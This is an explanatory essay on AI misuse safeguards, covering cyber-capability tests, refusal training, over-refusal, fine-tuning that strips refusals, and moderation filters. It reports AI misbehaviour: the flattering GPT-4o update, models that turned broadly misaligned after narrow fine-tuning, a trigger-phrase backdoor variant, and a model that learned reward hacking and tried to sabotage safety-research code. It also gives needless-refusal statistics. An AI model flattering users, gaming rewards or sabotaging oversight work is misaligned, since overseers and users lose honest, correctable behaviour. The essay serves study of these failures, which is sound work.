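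The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives an idea of the abilities those layers have to restrict. The institute, a British government research body, tested OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in the 11 attempts it completed, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

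These numbers measure only the models' ability. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, so the test can't show how often the public product would help with an attack. The numbers also aren't success rates against real companies. Thesis9 points out that no security team was watching the simulated network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The test also can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training, because all three models had been through both.

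Still, a jump like this changes what the safeguards have to do. If someone tricked GPT-5.6 Sol into attacking a network like Zero Energy, the attack would probably fail, but with either Astra model it might well work.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, which try to trick a model into giving forbidden help, compared with 59% for Sol. The share that got past the model fell almost fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. If people kept making the same requests, the expected harm would fall only if the average harm per answered request rose by less than that factor, and the tests don't measure harm. For an attack that Sol couldn't carry out at all, any success by Astra increases the expected harm. Filters and account checks should stop some of the 8.5%, but the answers they have to stop are now much more useful to an attacker.

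### An email like any other

In the March 2024 AI Snake Oil essay *AI safety is not a model property*, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that nobody can make a model safe against misuse by working on the model alone. Their first example is phishing. A phishing email might say that a project deadline is close and ask the recipient to open an attachment, as thousands of honest emails do. The malicious part is the attachment or a linked web page, and the model writing the email has no access to either. It could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

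Narayanan and Kapoor find the same problem elsewhere. Someone planning a biological attack would mostly ask about ordinary biology. A propagandist could ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context later. A request for an essay on the causes of the First World War can look the same whether or not it is someone's homework. In each case the model lacks the context needed to tell good uses from bad ones, so stricter refusals stop more honest users as well as dishonest ones. People can also combine individually harmless answers to do harm, though Narayanan and Kapoor support this with examples and don't measure it.

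The essay limits its argument mainly to misuse, and applies it less strongly to accidents and biased answers. It also makes an exception for sexual images of children, which a model should refuse to make because they are harmful however they are used. Memorised copyrighted text is another exception. The essay first listed intimate images of adults made without their consent as well, but dropped that example after a reader objected that the model can't determine whether the person pictured has agreed.

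They therefore recommend putting most defences outside the model. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses work against phishing whether a person or an AI wrote it. A provider can also review an account after the fact, when it can examine hundreds of requests and sometimes an actual attack. Red teaming, in which testers try to make a system do harm, should give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. Outsiders should lead it, because a developer has little reason to look hard for a misuse that it can't fix.

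Zero Energy is close to the kind of test they asked for. They wanted early warning of systems that could automate a complex cyberattack from start to finish, and the government institute that ran the test does not sell the models. Britain's reaction also fits their view of where defences belong. The National Cyber Security Centre said organisations must reassess their resilience now, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

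However, one of their supporting judgements is now out of date. They considered the extra risk from open models in cybersecurity to be low, based on an analysis of automated vulnerability detection. That may have been right for the models of early 2024, but it would be a poor guide to a downloadable model with the abilities of GPT-6.2 Astra.

### When refusing everyone is worth it

Suppose a model cannot tell honest askers from dishonest ones. It doesn't follow that it should answer them all. Let s be the share of people making a request who mean harm. Let D be the damage an answer does in the hands of one of them, counting only what it adds to what they could have done anyway, and let V be its value to each of the others, in the same units. Refusing everyone is better than answering everyone if

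sD > (1 − s)V

If one request in 1,000 for a deadline reminder comes from a phisher, refusing is better only if helping the phisher adds more than 999 times as much harm as helping one honest user does good. The added harm is probably well below that, because most phishing emails fail and a phisher can write one without help. For detailed instructions that could help someone kill thousands of people, refusing could be better even if only one asker in a million were dangerous. Sexual images of children have no legitimate value, so refusing is always better. In all three cases the model only has to recognise the kind of request, which it can often do without information about who sent it.

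A model can't check consent, so many developers have it refuse to make any nude images. In their correction about intimate images, Narayanan and Kapoor call that a worthwhile trade, though they would not say the same about refusing to write emails.

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, the AI policy researcher Cullen O'Keefe (2024) drew the general conclusion that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it. He argued that a blanket rule against either doesn't help. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that aligning models is useful, so the two sides are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. They still disagree about how many dangerous requests are like the email, where refusing does too much harm, and how many are like the weapon.

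The filtering experiments partly support both sides. A model that never learned a subject lacks knowledge of it in every product that uses the same weights, so this ignorance is clearly a property of the model. But it lasts only until someone fine-tunes the model or connects it to a search engine. With search, the product's safety depends partly on what the search tool can find.

### Telling the model more

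A product can also give the model some of the context it lacks. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. In the inequality, a flagged account has a higher s, so the model should refuse some requests that it answers for everyone else. OpenAI also now considers more context when monitoring these users, and has improved how its safeguards handle context from several conversations. That should help against people who spread a harmful project over many innocent-looking questions.

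This weakens the claim that developers can't leave decisions about misuse to a model, but it supports the point that the information, in this case the flag, comes from outside the weights. Somebody has to decide which accounts to flag, and a new account offers little evidence either way. Some security researchers will look like attackers because they ask the same questions, and those who are wrongly flagged will get more refusals.

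Agents also reduce the missing context, because they carry out many steps themselves. In the phishing example, the request can pass for marketing because the model writes one email and somebody else does the rest. When a model finds its own way into a network, as in Zero Energy, its context includes the whole attack, which can't be mistaken for marketing. That context may still not show whether the network's owner has agreed. A security firm testing a client's defences could give the model the same instructions as a criminal, and a letter of permission pasted into the chat is easy to forge. Such requests call for verified facts about the customer, which the provider's account checks can supply much better than the model can.

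Products also differ in how they tell a model to use its abilities. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) ran 220,000 tests of how well models spot phishing when handling incoming email, using 11 models and 10 kinds of system prompt. One model let through anything from under 1% to 97% of the phishing emails, depending on the prompt. An assistant that distrusts every message will also let little phishing through, so a very low rate isn't necessarily good. But because the range is so wide, a company can learn almost nothing about the assistant it is about to install from a single phishing score for the model.

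### Upstream and downstream

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes between two kinds of safety work. Upstream work, which AI developers mostly do, examines what a model can do in general, such as whether it could help someone make a bomb. Downstream work, which engineers were doing long before chatbots, examines what could go wrong with a particular system in a particular place.

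A humanoid robot in a care home may touch frail people who move unpredictably, so it needs a limit on the force it can use. In a factory, the people at risk are more likely to be maintenance staff, and the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. An inspector who examined the robot without knowing where it would be used couldn't say which safeguard mattered more.

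Some engineering standards let a manufacturer assess a component without knowing its final use. One of the three authors advised on such a case, a flat electric motor for cars. A carmaker could fit one at every wheel, one at each front wheel plus one on the rear axle, or motors only at the back, and the analysis had to cover every arrangement. McDermid and colleagues conclude that this kind of analysis is harder than analysing an actual design. It must be far harder for a general-purpose language model than for a car motor.

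They still see a use for upstream work, and are more constructive on this point than either side of the 2024 exchange. Tests of a model can show how it tends to fail, and the people building a product can then work out what each failure would mean in their setting. For example, developers know that AI systems often do worse when conditions differ from those in training. If a self-driving car trained in France were to be used in Germany, its makers would need to ask which road signs look different and whether any of the differences could cause a crash.

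McDermid and colleagues propose building a safety case in modules. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. One module would cover the general-purpose model, another its adaptation to a specific purpose, and a third the complete system. If the developer changed the model, a deployer could see which parts of its own argument depended on the old version.

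They also compare the two fields' standards of reliability. Traditional targets for dangerous failures can be one in a million hours of operation or lower, while jailbreaks of AI models have succeeded tens of percent of the time. GPT-6 Astra's 8.5% on OpenAI's tests is better but still very far from one in a million. The comparison is loose because the traditional targets are per hour of operation, while the jailbreak rates are per deliberate attack. How much an 8.5% failure rate matters also depends on the product. A jailbreak may yield only a few paragraphs from a chatbot that can only draft text about network security, but it could lead to a break-in if the product is an agent with access to a company's systems.

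Traditional safety engineers try to prevent any single fault from causing an accident, usually by adding backups. This fails if the backups share a weakness, as the two safeguards did in the example with disguised requests, and engineers call that a common-mode failure. McDermid and colleagues warn that two AI models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations, and that a safeguard made by fine-tuning the main model may inherit its faults. They are especially sceptical of plans to use one AI system to show that another is safe.

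## Fine-tuning: how refusals are added and how they are lost

A base model may answer the cleaning manager's question, turn it into a quiz or refuse it. Safety training changes the probability of each continuation, m(a|r) in the sum for H, in every product that uses the new weights.

### From base model to assistant

Developers usually start by training the base model to predict example answers, much as it earlier learned to predict web pages. People or existing models write good answers to many kinds of request. One example might pair a question about cleaning products with a list of combinations to avoid and advice to open a window, and another a request for a phishing email with a refusal. After enough examples, the model answers questions instead of following them with more questions, and it declines requests that resemble the ones refused in the examples.

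Examples show what a good answer looks like, but not how much worse the alternatives are. For that, developers collect comparisons. Someone reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score R that agrees with these choices. The usual formula for the probability that people prefer answer a to answer a′ is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(r,a) − R(r,a′)))

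A lead of two points therefore means that a should win about 88% of comparisons. The developer then has the assistant write its own answers, and adjusts its weights to raise the average of

R(r,a) − β · log(m(a|r) / m₀(a|r))

Here m₀ is the model before this stage and β sets the penalty for moving away from it. Without the penalty, the model can learn to give odd answers that the reward model scores highly but people dislike. Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues at OpenAI used this recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). People preferred the answers of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters.

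A reward can also come from a rule. A program can check whether code runs, and a language model can check whether an answer follows a written instruction such as "decline without lecturing".

Developers now also train models on whole written policies. Anthropic says it uses the later stages of Claude's training to instil the values in a document called Claude's constitution, partly by having crowd workers choose between answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes models that learn to reason before answering, which helps them apply specific policies to each request.

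*Compliance2LoRA* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) describes one such method, deliberative alignment. The developer gives the model a request with the relevant policy, collects its reasoning and answer, and then trains it to produce the same reasoning without seeing the policy. This makes the product cheaper to run. A 7-billion-parameter model used an average of 2,082 tokens per request with the policies in the prompt, compared with 633 when it had been trained on them instead.

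These steps make a harmful answer unlikely, but none of them reliably removes the underlying knowledge, so the model could usually still produce the answer. The wording of older refusals also suggests that some of the learning was shallow. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models refuse, counted 144 refusals from GPT-4o that gave no reason, and 72% of them used the same sentence. Two Llama 3.1 models also relied on a stock sentence, while newer models vary their wording and usually give a reason.

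### Needless refusals

The same training also makes models refuse harmless requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process, meaning how to stop a running program. The question shares most of its words with one about killing a snake. Training a model more heavily to refuse violent requests can make it refuse requests that only sound violent.

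We can picture the model ranking requests by how harmful they look and refusing everything above a cut-off. With a lower cut-off, it refuses more disguised harmful requests, but also more harmless requests from programmers. The developer has to improve the ranking to reduce both errors at once. Anthropic's tests of four recent models show both effects.

| Model | Helped with harm, API | Helped with harm, claude.ai | Refused needlessly, API | Refused needlessly, claude.ai |
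|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

*Calculated from Anthropic's results for single requests, with production filters off. The API tests used no system prompt.*

The claude.ai system prompt moved all four models towards fewer harmful answers and more needless refusals, as a lower cut-off for refusing would. But Fable 5 made fewer errors of both kinds than Sonnet 5 in both settings, so not every difference between models is a trade-off. The change from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 looks more like one. On cybersecurity tests in Claude Code, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably but also refused more legitimate ones.

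These rates depend heavily on how the prompts are chosen. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent Opus 5 the prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, a public collection of requests that look unsafe but are meant to be harmless. Anthropic's filter blocked 17.4% of them and the model refused a further 6.2%, almost 70 times the model's 0.09% refusal rate in Anthropic's API test. The OR-Bench-Hard prompts were selected because they were difficult for earlier models, so the 6.2% doesn't estimate how often ordinary users are refused. The result does show that people who blame the model for a needless refusal will often be wrong, because the filter blocked the request.

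Models seem to refuse harmless requests more often in speech than in text. *AOR-Bench* (2026), a test of models that take audio as input, found that Gemini-2.5 refused an average of 66.2% of harmless spoken requests that seemed harmful, and Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8%. Every model refused less often when it also received a written description of the background, so missing context probably explains some of these refusals.

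One remedy is to reward the model for not refusing. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes training in which two other models score each answer to a harmless prompt, one for helpfulness and one for not refusing, and the assistant learns from the average. The paper also grades replies on a five-point scale, from a direct answer to one that scolds the user or ends the conversation. A count of refusals would miss these differences. For example, the cleaning manager loses little if the model withholds gas yields but lists the products to keep apart.

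Since GPT-5, OpenAI has trained its models towards partial answers of this kind, which it calls safe completions. A model trained to refuse has to judge whether a user's intentions are good or bad, which a dual-use request often doesn't reveal. Safe-completion training focuses on the safety of the answer instead, and rewards the most helpful safe answer. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its two predecessors, refuses fewer harmless ones and adds fewer judgmental caveats. As with GPT-5, OpenAI tested the model on conversations chosen for their difficulty.

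A partial answer can also reveal too much. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 in the first column of the table came from questions about illegal drugs. Anthropic found that in one case Fable 5.1 declined to name an injection dose but then described in detail how to make an injection safer. Anthropic says it grades such answers strictly. Many of them discouraged drug use, and a drug charity might consider the injection answer exactly right.

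### The GPT-4o update

A model can do well on tests of both errors and still answer in ways that do harm. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users and, by OpenAI's account, also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Users posted conversations in which it praised absurd business plans, and one in which it congratulated someone for stopping their medication.

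OpenAI explained the cause in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that this reward, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A hypothetical example shows how a model can become more flattering without anyone asking for flattery. Suppose the main reward gives a frank answer 3 points and a flattering one 2, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give them 1 and 3. If the ratings are weighted at one-fifth, the frank answer scores higher, 3.2 to 2.6. If they are weighted at three-fifths, the flattering answer scores higher, 3.8 to 3.6, and training makes the model more flattering for everyone.

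Before launch, the update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update based on the test and trial results. The trial was a weak safeguard against sycophancy because people who enjoy being flattered will approve of a flattering model in a trial, just as they do when they give thumbs-up ratings.

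OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of 27 April, which quickly reduced the problem. The next day it began restoring the old model, which took about 24 hours. It later said it would treat behaviour problems like this one as reasons to block a launch.

The case is close to a natural experiment on fine-tuning, because OpenAI reported no change to its filters or usage policy. A filter for violence or sexual content would not have blocked praise for a bad idea anyway. The experiment is imperfect because OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory. It said that stored memories made the flattery worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

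### When a customer trains the model

If the cleaning firm wanted answers in its house style, it could fine-tune a model on a few thousand old help-desk messages. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi et al., 2023) showed that fine-tuning like this could weaken refusals even if nobody intended it to.

"Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!" reports experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's commercial service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights Meta had published. After fine-tuning, each model was tested on 330 harmful instructions, and GPT-4 graded the answers. Fine-tuning on a handful of harmful examples removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals and cost less than a dollar. Everyday data also weakened refusals, though less severely. The experiments used Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions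 and answers in which a screen for harmful content would have found little to reject. After training on it, GPT-3.5 Turbo fully complied with about 30% of the harmful instructions, up from about 5%, and Llama with about 16%, up from under 1%.

A likely reason is that safety training had changed the models too little. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues found that safety-trained models differed from their base versions mostly in the first few tokens of an answer, where a refusal begins. Alpaca's answers all start by doing what the user asked. Training on thousands of them makes a model more likely to start any answer that way, and the rest of the answer tends to follow from the start. GPT-4o's stock refusal sentence is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

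Both models in the 2023 study are obsolete, so its percentages are weak evidence about current ones. Customers should still repeat their safety tests after any fine-tuning, because the original developer tested different weights. In the 2023 experiments, adding refusal examples to the training data helped but did not fully restore the original behaviour. A company that changes a model substantially may also take on its own legal duties.

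### A narrow task with broad effects

Weakened refusals are easy to test for, but fine-tuning can also cause harmful behavior that is harder to test for. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan, Warncke et al., 2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. The examples contained nothing about ethics or AI. But when asked open questions on other subjects, the tuned model sometimes said that AI should enslave humanity, or gave dangerous advice to a user who was bored.

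On eight questions the researchers had selected, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned in this way, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was around 6%, so the better-known 20% figure partly reflects which questions were chosen. A later version of the work, published in *Nature* in 2026, reported rates as high as 50% in some models.

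Two comparison models showed no such change. One learned from secure code, and the other from the same insecure code, but with users saying they needed it for a security class. Insecure code alone therefore doesn't explain the effect. It seems to have mattered that the assistant in the original examples was deceiving someone.

The researchers also compared the model trained on insecure code with one that others had fine-tuned to accept harmful requests. The latter complied with far more harmful requests but gave fewer misaligned answers to innocent questions. The model trained on insecure code still refused most harmful requests, so a company that tested only for refusals could have passed it as safe. Another version wrote insecure code only when the request contained a certain phrase. It also gave misaligned answers almost only when that phrase was present, so someone who didn't know the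 phrase would have found little wrong.

Turner, Soligo, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect without using code, by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the resulting answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. A firm that fine-tuned a health assistant on careless advice could in principle cause this by accident.

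Developers can cause it as well. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues at Anthropic let a model learn to cheat on coding tasks from the company's real training. The model then behaved badly in other situations, and in one test it tried to sabotage code meant for safety research 12% of the time. Safety training on ordinary chats made it behave well in chats, but much of the problem remained when it worked as an agent. The researchers largely prevented the bad behaviour from spreading by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks. This resembles the result with the security class, where a legitimate reason for the same behaviour also prevented the spread.

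Researchers have proposed two compatible explanations. The first is that a model has read about many kinds of people, and the easiest way to predict an assistant that quietly harms its users may be to imitate a malicious person in general. Wang, Dupré la Tour, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI found evidence for this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They identified a pattern of internal activity linked to morally bad characters, and could make the model's answers better or worse by weakening or strengthening it. Fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples was enough to restore normal behaviour.

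The second explanation is about how training works. Turner, Soligo and colleagues later found that a general change towards harmful behaviour fits the training examples with a smaller adjustment to the weights than a change confined to, say, medical advice, so training tends to reach the general change first. This would explain why the effect is common, and the persona experiments help explain its form.

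### Fitting a model to chosen policies

Some deployers have good reasons to want fewer refusals. A tool for crime novelists has to be able to describe violence, and a sexual health clinic needs frank answers about sex. Training a separate model for each combination of policies soon becomes impractical, because even eight on-or-off policies make 256 combinations.

Pathmanathan and Huang tried to cover all the policies with one system. They kept the main model's weights fixed and used LoRA, which adds a small set of extra weights. A second network takes the chosen policies as input and generates the extra weights to match. They trained it on examples written with and without each policy, and on pairs of better and worse answers.

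With all policies on, their version of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave safe responses to 97.6% of harmful prompts, compared with 80.0% for the original and 97.0% for one trained by deliberative alignment. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the figures were 90.1%, 70.8% and 84.5%. A separate safety classifier graded the responses. The scores measure only safety, so they don't show whether the extra training also made the models refuse harmless requests.

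Switching a policy off worked less well. In a version trained on examples alone, the larger model still gave safe responses to 90.9% of prompts when the policy for that kind of harm was off, and the smaller one to 83.9%. Both were safer with the relevant policy off than the original models had been. Switching off a policy reduced safe responses least for subjects such as physical violence, where the original model already tended to refuse. When the sexual content policy was off, the model reasoned about it less but still gave safe answers. The crime novelists might therefore switch off the violence policy and still find that the model avoids violent content. That is better than a switch that removes more safeguards than the deployer wanted, but deployers don't yet have precise control.

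GPT-6 Astra uses a simpler version of the same idea. OpenAI trained one model to apply stricter limits when a user is known or predicted to be under 18, such as limits on romantic role play and age-restricted goods. The product supplies the age information, and the model's weights encode both sets of behavior. If the age prediction is wrong, the model will apply the wrong limits even if it follows its training perfectly.

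### What remains after the weights change

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) lists twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI while people are using it, and rates fifteen as based on technology that major providers already have in production. He then considers how well each would work against different opponents, including someone who fine-tunes the model to escape control. Whether a safeguard survives when someone alters the model depends mainly on where the safeguard runs.

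| Where the safeguard runs | Examples | Customer fine-tunes on the provider's servers | Someone runs altered weights privately |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the weights | Learned refusals | May weaken or disappear | May weaken or disappear |
| In the software that runs the model | Tool permissions, isolated environments for running code | Remains if the customer doesn't control that software | Only if the operator adds it |
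| On the provider's platform | Separate filters, usage limits, account suspension | Remains | Absent |

*Based on Ansari's three groups of safeguards, applied to two situations.*

Ansari's own ratings are more pessimistic than the third column. He rates output filtering as inadequate even against a fine-tuner with moderate resources, and tool permissions, isolated environments and account suspension as inadequate against a well-resourced one. He deliberately scores each safeguard as a whole, giving no credit for parts outside the model that would survive fine-tuning. This approach suits a downloaded model, whose operator controls everything. It is too pessimistic for a model on the provider's servers, where a separate filter still checks every answer, unless the customer has trained the model to disguise what it writes.

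Some safeguards detect that a model has been altered instead of trying to restrain it. For example, secure hardware could certify which weights produced an answer. Ansari rates several of these checks higher than filters against fine-tuners, though providers don't yet offer the hardware version to API customers. The ratings are his own judgments. A second person independently rated seven of the twenty mechanisms for readiness and gave exactly the same rating on five.

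None of this applies to a model on a private computer, because, as Ansari notes, no shared system monitors it. He suggests that governments would have to rely on controls over the chips instead. The only safeguards that stay with the weights are the safety training, which people have removed many times, and any gaps the developer left in the model's knowledge.

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, counted 8,608 public repositories of language models that people had modified to weaken their safeguards. There are fewer distinct models than repositories, because people repackage the same model in several formats. He tested 20 of the modified models on unsafe requests, including requests for election disinformation and criminal instructions. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. Smaller models sometimes complied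 as readily as much larger ones. The 20 most popular publishers accounted for nearly 86% of downloads, so a hosting site could limit most downloads by restricting a few accounts, at least until the publishers moved elsewhere.

With image models, people more often add an ability than remove a refusal. A base model may be unable to draw a particular private person, but a small add-on trained on photographs of that person can teach it to. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt found almost 35,000 downloadable variants made to depict identifiable people, most of them on the model-sharing site Civitai. About 96% of the people depicted were women, and many variants were meant for making sexual images. People had downloaded the variants almost 15 million times by May 2025, when Civitai banned models of real people. Download counts don't show how many images people made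 or whether anyone depicted had agreed.

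## Moderation filters: checking what goes in and what comes out

A moderation filter runs outside the model, so it can catch a harmful answer even if fine-tuning has weakened the model's refusals. In the sum for H, the filter sets f(r,a), the probability that an answer gets through. Deployers need extra computing to run the filter, and it blocks some users' harmless requests.

### From a score to a decision

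A deployer can build its own filter or call an existing one through a moderation API. OpenAI offers one for free. The deployer's software sends a text or an image, and the API returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories, including harassment, self-harm, violence and advice on illicit acts. A higher score means the filter is more confident that the item belongs in the category. In OpenAI's example, a frame from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence. A film archive would want to allow that frame but an app for small children would not, so the deployer has to decide at which scores to block the item, warn the user, reroute the request or just log it.

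The usual way to decide is to set a threshold. Suppose a filter scores 10,000 answers, 100 of them harmful, with these invented results.

| Block if the score is above | Harmful answers blocked | Harmful answers missed | Harmless answers blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 95 | 5 | 1,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 blocks 30 more harmful answers and 90 more harmless ones, or three harmless answers for each harmful one. Lowering it again to 0.2 blocks 60 more harmless answers for each additional harmful one. So 0.5 is the best of the three thresholds if missing a harmful answer is between three and 60 times as bad as blocking a harmless one.

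Lower thresholds are reasonable for actions milder than blocking. The deployer might block answers that score above 0.9, send those between 0.5 and 0.9 to a human reviewer, and only log those between 0.2 and 0.5. The reviewer would then read 120 answers, a quarter of them harmful.

If the score p were the true probability that an item is harmful, the deployer could calculate where to draw the line. In the earlier inequality for refusing everyone, p would replace s, the share of dangerous askers, and blocking would be better when

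p > V / (V + D)

If the damage from a harmful item is 99 times the value of a harmless one, the filter should block any item whose probability of being harmful is above 0.01. But a filter's scores aren't necessarily true probabilities. OpenAI describes its scores as the model's confidence, and warns that customers who set their own thresholds may have to recalibrate them when OpenAI updates the filter.

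OpenAI makes this filter optional. A customer who generates text through the API can request moderation scores with it, but the scores don't affect the model's answer, so the customer's software has to block any unsafe answers. Providers may also run their own filters that customers can't switch off, but these often target a few severe dangers and may not cover problems such as harassment.

A customer who does use the scores can still misread them. Only six of the 13 categories cover images. An image sent without text scores 0 in the other seven, which looks like a clean result but means the filter didn't check those categories. If the filter fails, the API can return an error instead of scores, so software that treats a missing score as a low one will let everything through until the fault is fixed. A refusal can also score high because it mentions the harmful subject. OpenAI therefore advises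 treating scores as signals, not as automatic decisions to block.

Accuracy also varies between categories. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports an AUPRC score for each one. This measure combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall (the share of harmful items caught) over all possible thresholds, and a perfect filter scores 1. The September 2024 version of the filter scored 0.950 for sexual content and 0.875 for violence, but 0.747 for illicit advice, 0.673 for self-harm instructions and 0.637 for threatening harassment.

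Every narrow category scored lower than the broad one it belongs to. This may be partly because narrow categories contain fewer examples, which lowers AUPRC even if the filter ranks items equally well. For the same reason, the scores can't be used to predict how many flags will be correct in a product where harmful items are much rarer than in the test.

A filter can also wrongly learn from its training data to treat the mention of an ethnic group as a sign of hate. To counter this, OpenAI trained an earlier version of its filter on pairs of sentences such as "[subject] is selfish", where the subject was a group of people or an object such as a blanket. Adding 69,000 artificial examples raised the average AUPRC for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551.

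### Filters that read the rules

OpenAI's moderation API has fixed categories, which the filter learned in training. A deployer with different rules can change the thresholds but not what the categories mean. The deployer can instead use a language model that takes the rules as input along with the text to be checked. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are open-weight models of this kind, fine-tuned for moderation. The model's output is in effect one word, such as "unsafe", and the probability it assigns to that word can serve as the score.

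OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-safeguard models also classify content against a policy that the deployer supplies. OpenAI recommends them only for this job, not for chatting with users. A publisher of crime fiction could write a policy that allows violent scenes but not working instructions for causing harm, and could change it within hours without training a model. The drawback is the computation needed for a language model to process the policy and the conversation each time.

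A deployer could also ask a general model whether a request is harmful, instead of using a specialised filter. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, compared the two approaches in January and February 2025 and published the results in *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*. It tested five specialised products on 990 plain prompts, split equally between harmless, borderline and harmful, and on more than 5,000 versions rewritten to get past safeguards. The general models, which included GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5, received little more than an instruction to classify the prompt as harmful or benign.

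The general models did better overall. Two products, LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, caught none of the plainly worded harmful questions in some of the most dangerous categories. Some products seemed to recognise little beyond the wording of known attacks, so they flagged a request for a hot chocolate recipe if it used that wording. CeSIA tested Llama Guard only on the plain prompts, where it did worse than every general model.

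The comparison is a little unfair to products such as Prompt Guard, which are designed to spot attempts to trick a model, not to judge the subject of a prompt. CeSIA answers that a filter in real use faces both problems. A bigger weakness is that the comparison's overall score leaves out borderline prompts because people can reasonably disagree about them. These are the dual-use requests on which a deployer most needs help. Half of the score is also for avoiding false positives. If that half measures the share of harmless prompts passed, a filter gets 50% whether it flags nothing or everything.

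The general models were also inconsistent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's judgement of a prompt conflicted with its response about 30% of the time, usually because it answered questions that it classified as harmful when asked to judge them. For Mistral Large and Grok-2, the figure was over 50%. So a second copy of the same model can be a useful filter for the first. In a trial of only 100 prompts, a vote between three models raised detection to 94%, from 90% for the best of the three.

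All these models are now old, and CeSIA warns that newer or proprietary filters might give different results. A more lasting objection, raised by a commenter on the study, is that having a model check every request it receives roughly doubles the computing cost.

### Known images and new ones

Images of child sexual abuse need separate tools, because possessing them is a crime in most countries. OpenAI tells customers not to send suspected images to its ordinary moderation API, whose category for sexual content about children covers only text.

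The oldest method looks for copies of abuse images that investigators have already identified. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* describes how perceptual hash matching does this. Software calculates a digital fingerprint of an uploaded image and compares it with those of the known images. The fingerprints are designed to match even if someone has resized or compressed the picture. A company can therefore search for illegal images without keeping a collection of them.

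Matching cannot detect new images, and an image generator can make as many as its user wants, so a company needs a classifier to detect them. Tech Policy Press describes two ways to build one. Developers can train a model on real abuse images through an organisation that may lawfully hold them, or combine a nudity detector with a model that estimates age. The second approach avoids handling illegal images but misses abuse where the child's face is hidden or the nudity isn't explicit.

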